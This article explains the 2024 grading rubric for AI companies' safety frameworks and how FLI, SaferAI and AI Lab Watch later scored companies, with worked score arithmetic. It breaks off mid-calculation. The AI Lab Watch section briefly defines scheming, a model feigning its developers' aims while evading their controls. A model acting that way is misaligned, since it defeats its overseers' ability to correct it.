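# The 2024 grading rubric for AI safety frameworks and the ratings that followed it

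## What the rubric grades and how it works

An AI safety framework is a company's published policy for keeping catastrophic risks from its most capable AI systems at an acceptable level. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. In September 2024, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a way for outsiders to grade these frameworks in their paper *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. The rubric has seven criteria, 21 indicators that make the criteria concrete, and a grading scale from A to F.

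### What companies put in a safety framework

Most frameworks center on "if-then commitments", promises that take effect when a model reaches some level of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by over 100 experts, gives a typical example: if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will add stronger security, controls on who can use the model, and real-time monitoring.

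To make promises like that, a company has to do four kinds of work. It identifies risks by choosing which dangers to watch for and working out how a model could contribute to them. It assesses risks by testing models against thresholds set in advance. It mitigates risks, mainly by protecting the model's weights (the trained numbers a thief would need) and by making the deployed product hard to misuse. It also governs the process. Someone has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, someone else should check that decision, and the company needs a procedure for changing the policy. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists nearly the same components but counts thresholds as a fifth.

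OpenAI's framework is a fairly clear example. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself, and it sets two thresholds. A model rated "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards and security controls for it. A model rated "Critical" could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until its protections meet a higher standard. This is a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or deploying a system whose risks the company cannot adequately control.

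METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Only a few companies followed until the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government announced the commitments the same day in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Any signatory without a safety framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

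The commitments also specify some of what the frameworks should contain. In AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies agree to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they chose those thresholds, and describe what they will do if a model reaches them. In the extreme case, they agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

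Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung counted 13 companies whose frameworks were due by February 2025, in addition to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had them. Many of those frameworks did appear, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled that year, to at least twelve. Compliance was still uneven. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, includes ten of the original sixteen signatories, plus Magic and Nvidia. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing when METR compiled it. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

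By the time the rubric appeared, the signatories had a deadline and an outline for their frameworks, but there was no agreed way to tell a good framework from a bad one. They had promised to explain how outside parties, "if at all", take part in judging whether the frameworks are adequate, but nobody had told those parties how to judge.

### The case for outside grading

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung give four reasons for grading. The most modest is that graders find faults, which companies can then fix. A second is that if grades are public and comparable, companies may try to outdo one another on safety, in what the authors call a "race to the top". This depends on whether people whose opinion a company cares about, such as customers, staff, investors or ministers, pay attention to the grades, which can't be known in advance from the rubric.

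The third reason for grading is that it prepares regulators. A government that may one day write rules for safety frameworks needs to know what a good one looks like, and grading voluntary ones is an easy way to learn. This argument became stronger when California enacted SB 53, a law on frontier AI, in September 2025. Its duties took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). The law requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, mitigations, the use of third-party assessors and the security of model weights. The law does not specify how good each approach has to be, so someone still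 needs a rubric to judge whether a developer's thresholds are weak or strict.

Finally, grades inform the public, who are unlikely to read a dozen technical policies. Ben Garfinkel, the director of the authors' institute, had made a similar point in the UK government's announcement from Seoul, saying he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

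A checklist would be simpler than grades, but it would give a vague sentence and a detailed protocol the same tick. It also can't distinguish between companies on elements they all have. METR compared the twelve published frameworks by recording which of nine common elements each one had. All twelve contain deployment safeguards, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updates. Even the most divisive element, a stated intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, appears in seven. METR was describing common ground, and its comparison does that well.

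### Three categories and seven criteria

The rubric's criteria fall into three categories. Effectiveness is whether the framework would keep risks at an acceptable level if the company followed it. Adherence is whether the company will follow it. Assurance is whether outsiders can tell if the framework would be effective and if the company will follow it.

| Category | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
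| Effectiveness | Credibility | Causal pathways; empirical evidence; expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Safety margins; redundancies; stress testing; revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Difficulty of the commitments; developer competence; resources committed |
| Adherence | Compliance | Ownership; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Access to resources; autonomy |
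| Assurance | Transparency | Clarity; comprehensiveness; rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Expert review; safety audits |

*Credibility* is about whether the plan would work. Graders look for a plausible causal account of how the company's measures would lower risk, evidence for it, and expert opinion. Meta's framework gives them some causal reasoning to assess. It starts from a catastrophic outcome, such as the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people of modest skill, and works back to scenarios that could produce it, such as a small cell learning to carry out complex laboratory work. A grader can dispute each step in that reasoning, while a bare list of forbidden capabilities would offer much less to examine.

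*Robustness* concerns how well the plan works when something unexpected happens. One consideration is whether the company leaves a margin between the point where it acts and the point where harm becomes likely. Google DeepMind's "early warning" evaluations, which have their own alert thresholds, are an attempt at such a margin. Redundancy means that if one safeguard fails, the others still work. Stress testing means that someone has tried to make the plan fail, and revision means that the company updates it as knowledge improves.

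Both criteria are hard to apply because they rely on the word "acceptable". To judge whether a framework keeps risk acceptable, a grader needs a risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk the company says it will accept, ideally given as a probability and a severity of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Two graders who read the same framework may therefore disagree about its credibility simply because they would tolerate different amounts of risk.

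The adherence criteria assess whether the company is likely to keep the commitments in its framework. Under *feasibility*, a grader compares the difficulty of the commitments with the skill and money available to keep them. Companies' records reflect how much harder some commitments are than others. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies did best on content provenance measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights. *Compliance* covers internal arrangements such as whether particular people are responsible for particular commitments, whether they have reasons to keep them, and who monitors them. *Empowerment* covers whether those people have the resources and independence to do the job. Nvidia's framework shows why empowerment deserves its own grade. It requires an independent committee to approve models in the highest risk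 tier, and gives Nvidia's own AI ethics committee as an example. A grader would want to know whether such a committee could really refuse a profitable product, and the framework alone doesn't show that.

Under assurance, *transparency* depends on how clear and complete the document is and whether the company explains its choices. *External scrutiny* depends on whether independent experts review the framework and whether auditors check how the company carries it out.

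These categories match the Seoul commitments fairly closely. The commitments are grouped under three outcomes: companies manage risks effectively, are accountable for doing so, and are transparent to outsiders. A company that took the commitments seriously would therefore have something to show in every category, though the similarity does not show that one was derived from the other.

### From A to F, by three routes

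A grader gives each criterion one of six grades, from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). The indicators guide the grader's judgement but get no grades themselves, so each company receives seven grades, one per criterion. These are more useful than a single verdict because they show where a company is weak. For example, they distinguish a company with a strong plan but no outside checks from one with outside checks but a weak plan.

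The authors suggest three ways of arriving at the letters.

- **Surveys.** Experts read a framework and grade it separately, and the organiser combines their answers. The authors would ideally have more than 20 experts. Surveys are fairly quick and can cover many companies, but the organiser learns little about why people disagree.
- **Delphi studies.** Experts again grade separately, and then see one another's anonymised reasons, discuss them, and may revise their grades in a further round. This takes more of everyone's time. In return, an expert who missed a clause, or who knows something the rest do not, can move the group, and anonymity makes it harder for a famous name to do the same by reputation.
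- **Audits.** The assessors receive confidential documents and access to staff. An audit goes deepest and needs the company's cooperation.

The choice matters more for some criteria than for others. Anyone can judge from the published document whether a framework is clear. But outsiders mostly can't see a company's resources, its incentives or the autonomy of its safety staff, so survey answers about adherence will largely be guesses about the company's character. Audits would help, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks were still limited, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist.

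Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung did not apply any of these methods to a real company. The table of grades in their paper is a hypothetical sample that shows what results would look like. Other raters have graded real companies, and at least one of their publications, SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), cites the rubric.

### Limitations, and the trouble with a total

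"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" acknowledges that its scheme has limitations, and several problems are clear from the design alone. Most of the criteria are abstract, and no instrument measures credibility or empowerment, so graders have to rely on judgement. That judgement requires expertise in AI safety, which is scarce, and some of the people who have it work for the companies under review. The seven criteria may also leave out something important. With six grades to choose from, two careful readers could easily disagree over whether a framework deserves a C or a D. A company that receives a low grade learns that something is wrong but not what to write instead.

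Combining the seven letter grades into one result carelessly can do damage. "A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" gives the example of a framework that earns an F on credibility and robustness and an A on the other five criteria. The company would follow this framework and outsiders could confirm that it did, but the framework would not keep anyone safe.

The arithmetic from here on is an addition and does not come from the paper. Let A count as 5, B as 4, and so on down to F as 0. The plain average of the seven grades is

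(0 + 0 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 7 = 25/7 ≈ 3.6,

which lies between a B and a C. A useless framework thus gets a respectable mark, because effectiveness supplies only two of the seven criteria. Averaging within each category first barely helps: the categories score 0, 5 and 5, with a mean of 3.3.

Multiplying the three category scores in the example instead gives 0 × 5 × 5 = 0, so transparency cannot make up for a plan that does not work. This fits the categories, since a company needs both an effective plan and the will to follow it.

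The remedy has gaps. If a framework gets F on credibility but A on robustness and in the other two categories, and each category score is the average of its criteria, effectiveness scores 2.5 and the product is 62.5 out of 125. A framework with no credibility would therefore get half marks. The result also depends on whether the grades are numbered from 0 or from 1. On a scale from 0 to 5, the paper's example, with one F and two As, scores 0, and a framework with E in every category scores 1. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper's example scores 1 × 6 × 6 = 36 and the straight-E framework scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which reverses their order.

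A rater might also think that effectiveness should count for more than assurance, and the paper's suggested product formula has weights for this purpose. They cannot do the job. Write x, y and z for a company's scores on effectiveness, adherence and assurance, and u, v and w for the weights. Then

(u·x) × (v·y) × (w·z) = (u·v·w) × (x·y·z).

The factor u·v·w is the same for every company. With positive weights, it stretches or shrinks all the totals together and leaves the ranking exactly as it was. (In an average, by contrast, weights do change rankings, and later raters with weighting schemes of their own could make use of that.)

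A rater who multiplies the scores together could give effectiveness more weight by raising its score to a power. Suppose one company scores 4 for effectiveness and 2 and 3 on the other two criteria, while a second company scores 3 on all three. Their products are 24 and 27, so the second company leads. Multiplying each effectiveness score by 3 changes the totals to 72 and 81, which keeps the second company ahead by the same proportion. Squaring the effectiveness scores instead gives 4² × 2 × 3 = 96 and 3² × 3 × 3 = 81, which puts the first company ahead.

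## How the rubric was received and whether later ratings used it

At least two of the outside raters drew on the rubric, but neither graded companies on its seven criteria. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, used it to help lay out one part of its first index of AI companies, then dropped that layout the following year. SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, adopted the rubric's argument for grading but took its own criteria from other sources.

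### Who was grading before September 2024

Outsiders began assessing AI companies' safety policies almost a year before the rubric appeared. Ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence checked each company's statement of its safety policies against 42 practices that the UK government had proposed. In April 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, a website that rates what AI companies do to avert extreme risks.

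Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung cite some of this work, including the Leverhulme review and another group's evaluation of Anthropic's framework against the same UK guidance, as well as SaferAI's comparison of Anthropic's framework with OpenAI's. They do not mention AI Lab Watch. They found only one earlier set of criteria for safety frameworks, a list of nine by Jack Titus. They claimed to add a way to distinguish levels of quality, whereas Titus had listed qualities that a framework should have.

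The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* followed on 11 December 2024. It lists SaferAI's Risk Management Ratings and AI Lab Watch as two of the most comprehensive related projects, so SaferAI's ratings were public by then. Their exact launch date is harder to establish, but it matters little because SaferAI was already comparing frameworks before the rubric existed.

The rubric came too late to have started the outside assessment of safety policies or shaped the original design of AI Lab Watch. It also did not prompt FLI's index, since FLI began collecting evidence on 14 May 2024, four months before the rubric came out. It could still have affected how FLI and SaferAI finished their work, but the dates alone don't show whether it did.

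### Two borrowed headings in FLI's first index

The Future of Life Institute credits the rubric in its account of the research behind the 2024 index. The institute writes that the structure of the safety-frameworks section "drew from relevant publications" by the Centre for the Governance of AI and METR, and it links to the rubric and to METR's comparison of common elements.

The rubric's influence is visible in the grading sheets, the tables of evidence that FLI gave its expert reviewers. The sheet for safety frameworks has eight indicators. Six cover what a framework contains: risk domains, thresholds, model evaluations, decision making, mitigations and conditional pauses. The other two, "Adherence" and "Assurance", share their names with two of the rubric's three categories. FLI doesn't cite the rubric next to them, but it credits the rubric for the section's structure a few pages earlier,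 so the shared names are probably not a coincidence.

FLI narrowed both ideas when it borrowed them. Its adherence row lists promises about internal governance. Anthropic's include an officer responsible for the policy, drills for safety incidents and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches. OpenAI's include a team that implements the framework and a group that advises the leadership. FLI found nothing relevant for Google DeepMind. These promises are close to the rubric's compliance criterion, but the row has little about the other two adherence criteria, feasibility and empowerment.

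FLI's assurance row lists promises to involve outsiders in oversight. Anthropic, for example, planned to have a third party check about once a year whether it was following its own procedures. The rubric's assurance category also covers transparency, which FLI's definition leaves out.

Effectiveness, the rubric's remaining category, has no row of its own, but it appears in the scale reviewers used. A framework earns a C if it "will probably protect society from unacceptable levels of risk" and external oversight encourages the company to comply. The first condition is nearly the same as the rubric's question about effectiveness and the second belongs under assurance, but FLI combines them in one grade. A reviewer who thinks a plan is excellent but sees no outside oversight has no obvious grade to give. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung had advised against a single overall score. So the rubric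 helped FLI decide what evidence to show its reviewers, but FLI did not adopt the rubric's way of grading that evidence.

Two phrases in the 2024 index could be mistaken for further references to the rubric. FLI mentions giving reviewers "a rough grading rubric for each domain", which refers to its own descriptions of the letter grades A to F. The index also mentions a Delphi process, one of the three methods the rubric paper recommends. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, by its own account, used that process with independent experts to assess risks, not to grade safety frameworks.

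### SaferAI keeps the argument and replaces the criteria

The fullest discussion of the rubric by another rater is in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper that SaferAI revised in March 2026. In it, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assess the frameworks of twelve companies. They cite the rubric for the claim that outside assessment can expose gaps and encourage companies to close them, and they say their list of four benefits of assessment builds on the rubric.

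Three of the four benefits are close to the rubric's own: pressure on a company's reputation, specific faults that the company can fix, and better information for regulators and the public. The fourth, that comparing companies shows what is feasible, is an addition. If one company publishes detailed capability thresholds or hires outside auditors, its rivals will find it harder to argue that doing so is impractical or premature. This works even if nobody cares about the grades, as long as one company moves first.

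Stelling and colleagues then put the rubric, along with Titus's nine criteria, among papers that "propose evaluation criteria without applying them", and present their own work as filling that gap. Their review of earlier work also lists several published assessments with scores or ratings, including AI Lab Watch, FLI's index and SaferAI's previous ratings, but no survey, Delphi study or audit based on the rubric. This is decent evidence that the rubric had not yet been applied some fifteen months after it appeared, though a company could have commissioned a confidential audit.

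SaferAI filled the gap with a different instrument, whose 65 criteria follow Campos and colleagues (2025). Siméon Campos is an author of both papers. Campos and colleagues propose managing AI risk by combining established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking with what AI companies have begun to do. Their proposal has four components: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

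Under the second component, a company first states its risk tolerance. It then picks a measurable sign of danger, called a key risk indicator, and a measurable sign that its safeguards work, called a key control indicator. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own threshold. If the company can't achieve that, it should pause development or deployment until it can. These steps are specific enough that a grader can check a published framework for each one.

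Stelling and colleagues object that the rubric's high-level criteria, such as "robustness", name important properties but "leave open what practices would satisfy them".

The objection about vagueness is mostly right, though a little harsh. The rubric gives four indicators for robustness and illustrates them with examples. A company might, for instance, list worst-case scenarios and check whether its framework would protect against each one, or apply safeguards before a model reaches the threshold that requires them. This gives graders more guidance than the word "robustness" alone. But one indicator is whether safety margins are "adequate", and graders must still decide what counts as adequate. The paper lists this problem first among the rubric's limitations.

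One argument for leaving the criteria open is that a grader with a specific list can reward only the approaches its writers thought of, even though companies can see from the list what to write. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung argue that credibility should not depend on current best practice. They suggest that the ideal framework might lean toward training no frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe. A grader using their rubric could give that framework an A for credibility, but one with a list of 65 practices might mark it down for omitting procedures that it had made unnecessary.

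In a footnote to the SaferAI paper, Stelling and colleagues predict that frameworks scoring highly on their 65 criteria would also score highly on higher-level rubrics like this one. That seems likely for external scrutiny, since both schemes look for independent checks. It is less clear for credibility, which is about whether the commitments would work. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are.

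Under the rubric's feasibility criterion, a company does worse if its promises are too ambitious for it to keep, whereas SaferAI's criteria generally give more points for more promises. A small developer that copied every commitment its larger rivals had made might therefore score higher with SaferAI but lower on the rubric. Stelling and colleagues offer this only as an expectation, though someone could test it by grading the same twelve frameworks both ways.

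### FLI moves to SaferAI's indicators

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) soon dropped its two borrowed headings. The Winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* has four indicators for safety frameworks, which are SaferAI's four components under the same names. FLI says it drew on SaferAI's indicator set and left the scoring to its own reviewers.

SaferAI's indicators must already have been in place in the previous edition, in summer 2025, at most about eight months after the first index. FLI kept 32 of that edition's 34 indicators for the winter edition. The two it removed were robustness tests by the UK's AI Safety Institute and the technology company Cisco, and the three it added concern companies' public commitments.

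By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) relied more on SaferAI's work. For FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026), SaferAI also shared the evidence behind its own assessment. The index's grading sheets closely follow SaferAI's subdivisions. Under risk governance, they cover decision making, advice and challenge, audit, oversight, culture and transparency, in the same order as the SaferAI paper. The table matches the rubric's categories with their nearest equivalents in the two indexes. The matches are approximate, and FLI does not make them itself.

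| Rubric category | Nearest match in FLI's 2024 index | Nearest match in FLI's July 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | The grading scale, and most of the six indicators on the framework's contents | Risk identification; risk analysis and evaluation; risk treatment |
| Adherence | "Adherence" | Risk governance: decision making, advice and challenge, oversight, culture |
| Assurance | "Assurance" | Risk governance: audit, transparency |

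The 2026 index still covers most of the rubric's concerns, but FLI no longer mentions the rubric. The rubric is absent from the index's bibliography, its grading sheets for safety frameworks and its section on related work, which names SaferAI, two projects by Stein-Perlman, a report by the OECD and a transparency index from Stanford.

The outside standards in those sheets are mostly rules that governments have written or overseen. The sheets compare each framework with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and, where relevant, with state laws from California, New York and Illinois. They also summarise relevant Chinese regulations and standards. Much of this material did not exist in late 2024, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) borrowed from the rubric. FLI treats the rules as context for its reviewers rather than as a marking scheme, but they now partly serve the purpose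 that a research institute's proposal once served.

In the 2026 index, SaferAI still uses the word "assurance", but for evidence that a model is safe even if the measures against theft and misuse fall short, such as a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable). The rubric used the word for whether outsiders can check a framework, so the shared word in 2026 is not evidence of borrowing. In 2024 it was good evidence, because it came with a similar meaning and an explicit credit.

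### Common ancestors and coincidences

Some of the remaining similarities have an older source. SaferAI's four components are almost identical to the four parts of a typical framework in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. But *A Grading Rubric* points out that the same parts appear in general risk management standards such as ISO 31000, and SaferAI set out to apply the methods of older industries. The two sets of parts could therefore have been developed independently.

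The rubric and FLI's 2024 sheet on safety frameworks also both drew on the Seoul commitments. The rubric notes that the commitments roughly match its three categories, and FLI's sheet began by summarising what companies had pledged in Seoul. A rater who started from those pledges would probably have looked for internal accountability and outside checks anyway, so the rubric itself may have contributed little more to the sheet than the two labels.

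Stelling and colleagues note that many of their criteria include practices that won broad support in a 2023 survey of experts led by Jonas Schuett, who later co-wrote the rubric. This connects SaferAI's criteria to one of the rubric's authors, but through his earlier work rather than the rubric.

FLI's use of an expert panel is weaker evidence that it drew on the rubric. The panel somewhat resembles the survey that "A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" proposes, since experts assign letter grades, may add reasons, and have their grades averaged. But averaging expert opinions is common, and FLI does not trace its procedure to the rubric. The paper calls for seven grades per framework and ideally more than 20 participants. FLI's 2024 panel had seven members, some of whom graded only the subjects they knew best, and FLI asked them for a single grade per company on safety frameworks as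 a whole. Robert Trager of the Centre for the Governance of AI joined the panel in 2026, which connects FLI to the institute where the rubric was written but does not show that he or anyone else on the panel graded with it.

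## How the later ratings turn evidence into scores

SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) each give a company's safety work a single score, but they use different evidence. SaferAI's staff mark the text of a company's safety framework against a checklist. AI Lab Watch, one person's scorecard, rated what companies did about extreme risks, whether or not they had promised to do it. FLI gathers evidence on many aspects of a company's conduct and asks a panel of experts to grade it. The safety framework accounts for all of a company's SaferAI score and a sixth of its FLI score. AI Lab Watch had no separate category for frameworks.

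### SaferAI marks the document

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, drew on everything a company had published, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. For the current ratings, Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, mainly because a framework is a standing commitment, while a paper may describe something the company did once. They also wanted to avoid favouring large companies, which publish more. Under this rule, Anthropic scores 0% for identifying unknown risks because its framework doesn't commit to open-ended red teaming, the search for dangers that nobody has listed in advance, although the company described the practice in a 2022 paper.

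The markers give each of the 65 criteria one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the subject and 10% if it barely acknowledges it. It gets 50% if it gives decent information but leaves important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because SaferAI thinks distinguishing no mention from a bare mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling efforts.

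Every criterion has its own checklist. For a qualitative risk tolerance, for example, markers look for a clear limit in each risk domain, such as an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks or a number of deaths for biological weapons. Firm promises earn more than phrases like "we may consider". Some criteria have two ways to earn full marks, so a company that doesn't evaluate its own models robustly can make up for it by commissioning robust evaluations from outsiders.

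One researcher marked risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk treatment, and another marked risk governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, checking that the reasons were sound and that the markers had treated the twelve companies alike. This produced 780 scores, and SaferAI published each one with quotations from the framework, the marker's reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. The explanations total over 100,000 words, for just over 100 pages of frameworks. This detail lets a company that disputes a score find the exact sentence at issue.

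### How Anthropic gets 34%

SaferAI combines the scores in layers, taking a weighted average at each one. For example, Anthropic's score for the risk identification dimension has three parts: known risks (40% of the weight), unknown risks (20%) and risk modeling (40%), which means working out step by step how a danger could lead to harm.

For known risks, Anthropic scores 50% on covering the risks in the literature and 25% on justifying what it leaves out. These count equally, so the average is 37.5%. For unknown risks it scores 0%. For risk modeling it gets 25% for using and publishing risk models, 21.25% for its methodology and 50% for having third parties validate the models:

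0.4 × 25 + 0.4 × 21.25 + 0.2 × 50 = 28.5

The dimension as a whole is then

0.4 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 28.5 = 26.4,

which SaferAI rounds to 26%. The other three dimensions work the same way. Anthropic scores 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, 41% for risk treatment and 49% for risk governance. All four dimensions have equal weight, so the overall score is

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25,

or 34%. The paper's appendix has 35% instead, which is probably a matter of rounding, since the same calculation with the decimals left in comes to about 34.7. For some other companies the appendix and the main text also differ on individual dimensions. OpenAI's governance score, for instance, is 39% in one and 35% in the other, though its total is 33% in both.

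Because the weights are nested, any single judgement has little effect on the total. Third-party validation of risk models is worth 20% of 40% of 25%, or 2% of the total. If a marker had given Anthropic 25% there instead of 50%, its overall score would have dropped by half a percentage point. A marker who was one step harsher on all 65 criteria would lower the total a great deal, and the second pair of reviewers is the main protection against that.

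Anthropic scores highest of the twelve with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere scores lowest with 8%, and the median is 18%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

SaferAI also calculates a peer ceiling, the score of an imaginary company that matches the best-scoring company on every criterion. It comes to 51%, almost three times the median. Some of those best scores come from companies near the bottom, whose practices the leaders could copy. Naver scores only 10% overall but ties with OpenAI for the best score, 90%, on having a board committee that oversees risk decisions. Cohere, in last place overall, has the top score for concentrating on the most severe and probable risks.

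The ceiling varies widely between dimensions. It is 75% for risk governance, where the median company scores 20%, so companies could improve a lot by copying each other. For risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is only 28%, partly because no company scores above zero for expressing its risk tolerance as a numerical severity and probability. Copying would therefore hardly help companies decide how much risk is too much.

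### An old policy and a newer update

SaferAI's 34% score is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. After SaferAI finished its assessment, Anthropic replaced the version 2 series with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) on 24 February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The February change was large. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from GovAI, the institute that produced the rubric, earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The reviewers for FLI's 2026 index concluded that Anthropic had since rolled back that commitment.

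SaferAI's weights limit how much this would lower Anthropic's score. The criterion for a pause commitment is worth 20% of 65% of 25%, or 3.25% of the total. Anthropic's older policy earned 50% on it. Losing all of that would lower the company's score by about 1.6 points, enough to put it slightly behind OpenAI if nothing else changed. But other parts of the policy did change, and version 3.0's sections on risk reports and on external review of those reports could gain points elsewhere.

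SaferAI has also updated its ratings since the paper, most recently in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The percentages given here are therefore the paper's results, not SaferAI's current ratings.

Scores can change considerably within a few months. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) gives SaferAI's scores for five companies as of July 2025, with the same main weights. xAI scored 5% for risk identification then and 22% in the paper, and it published the final version of its framework in between, in August 2025. Meta's score fell from 33% to 23%, mostly because its risk modeling score fell from 69% to 41%. Still older ratings are harder to compare because they used a different scale. *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, a post about SaferAI's rating system, describes grades out of 5, with "strong" risk management starting above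 4.

### AI Lab Watch, a scorecard from 2024 and 2025

Zach Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the AI Lab Watch scorecard in September 2025. He had earlier rebuilt it from scratch. The July 2025 version grades seven companies on practices such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, publishing safety research and sharing information about incidents.

Stein-Perlman grouped his criteria into seven categories. He weighted both the criteria and the categories by how important they were for safety at the time and by how much he could learn about them from the available evidence. The table shows how the categories add up for Anthropic. The last column is each category's weight multiplied by its score.

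| Category | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points toward the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 11.88 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 0.63 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 9.52 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 1.44 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0.36 |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 2.80 |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0.84 |
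| **Total** | **100%** | | **27.47** |

The site rounded this to 27%, the highest score on the scorecard. Google DeepMind had 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%.

More than three quarters of Anthropic's points came from risk assessment and safety research. The company scored only 3% for preventing scheming, where a model pretends to share its developers' aims while working to get around their controls. The best score in that category was Google DeepMind's 8%. Because the category carries a fifth of the weight, these low scores pulled down every company's total. A company with Anthropic's scheming score and full marks in the other six categories would have reached about 80%.

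Stein-Perlman did not put much faith in the totals. He wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post announcing the rebuilt version, that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. On the site, he called the scores and weights largely "judgment calls". Anyone can redo his arithmetic, as in the table, but the scorecard reflects one person's view of what matters, and no second marker checked the scores.

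Stein-Perlman announced on the site that he "may return or hand it off to someone else in the future". FLI's 2026 index still used the site's record of companies' safety research, and added newer work and companies that the site had left out.

### FLI's panel and its letter grades

FLI's summer 2026 index covers nine companies, chosen mainly because they build the most capable models. FLI staff collect evidence for 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each indicator is an item of evidence, such as a company's whistleblowing policy or its results on a safety benchmark, and has no score that counts toward the total.

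Most of the evidence is public. FLI also sends each company a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. This year's survey asked whether outside evaluators have financial ties to the company whose models they test. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, but xAI, which had responded before, did not.

On 3 June 2026 FLI gave the evidence sheets and survey results to seven experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Each expert graded only the domains in their expertise and gave every company one letter grade per domain. The sheets define each grade in absolute terms, so in principle every company could fail. Reviewers decide how much each indicator counts, so in the safety-frameworks domain one might give the most weight to thresholds and another to whether anybody can overrule the chief executive.

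FLI then converts the letters to numbers on the US university scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0, with steps for plus and minus. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, regardless of how many reviewers graded it or how many indicators it has (ten for information sharing, four for safety frameworks).

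The results for the five companies that have published frameworks are as follows.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |

Anthropic's overall score is nearly possible to reconstruct. Its domain grades are C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, which gives

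(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55.

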